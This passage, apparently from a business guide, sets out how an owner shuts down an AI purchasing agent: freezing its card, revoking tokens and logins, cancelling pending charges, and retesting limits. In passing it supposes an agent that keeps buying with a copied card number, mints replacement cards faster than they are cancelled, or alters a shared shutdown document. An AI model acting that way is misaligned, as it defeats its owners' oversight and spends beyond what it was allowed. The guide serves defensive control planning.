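1. **Card.** Freeze the agent's card and stop all refills. If anyone might have a key that can unfreeze it, cancel it. With several Stripe cards in the agent's name, deactivating the cardholder stops new purchases and recurring charges on all of them at once. At Mercury, a freeze takes effect immediately.
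2. **Tokens.** Revoke the agent's connections and make its keys expire immediately. In each Stripe account the agent could use, an administrator can revoke all of a team member's connector sessions together, or turn off connector access for the whole team, according to Stripe. Nobody should approve any request from the agent that is still waiting. The owner should also tell the bank to stop sharing account data.
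3. **Logins.** Remove any bank user created for the agent, change the passwords it could have read, and sign out its sessions at shops and in email. If the agent could read a mailbox that receives password resets, change that password before the others.
4. **Pending charges.** List every approved charge that a merchant hasn't collected, and ask each shop to cancel the order. Tell the issuer and the bank that the agent no longer has permission to act, and note the time.

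The owner freezes the card before revoking the agent's tokens because a freeze takes seconds, and an agent with a copied card number can keep buying after it loses its tokens. If the agent has a key that can create cards, the owner should make that key expire first, or the agent could replace each card as fast as someone cancels it.

The owner is the natural person to do this, with the office manager as deputy. Both need their own logins with permission to freeze cards and revoke access, and both should take part in the timed test. They should keep the steps and the bank's phone number on paper, since the agent may be able to read or change a shared document. An automatic monitor can freeze the card overnight, but a person should complete the other steps.

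After the fourth step of the shutdown, someone should keep checking the card for at least a month, because some merchants can take up to 31 days to collect. The owner can then replace the estimated loss with the actual one. If a temporary freeze is still in place, someone also has to cancel the card or renew the freeze before it ends.

### When to repeat the tests

The toner company should run the full plan before the agent makes its first purchase and every three months after that. It should also repeat the relevant tests whenever something changes: the token test for a new model or connection, the limit tests for a replacement card, and the timed freeze for a new office manager. Whoever reconnects the agent to Stripe every 14 days chooses its permissions again, so that person should check each time that the token still can't send money.

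Providers can change the maximum loss without any action by the owner. Qonto, a European provider of business accounts, switched its card limits from 30 rolling days to calendar months and told customers that it didn't expect this to affect their operations or finances. That is probably true for a business with ordinary spending, but for an owner relying on a €1,000 limit to contain an agent, the change doubled the most the agent could spend in a few hours to €2,000. An owner who receives such a notice should recalculate the maximum loss that day and lower the limit if necessary.
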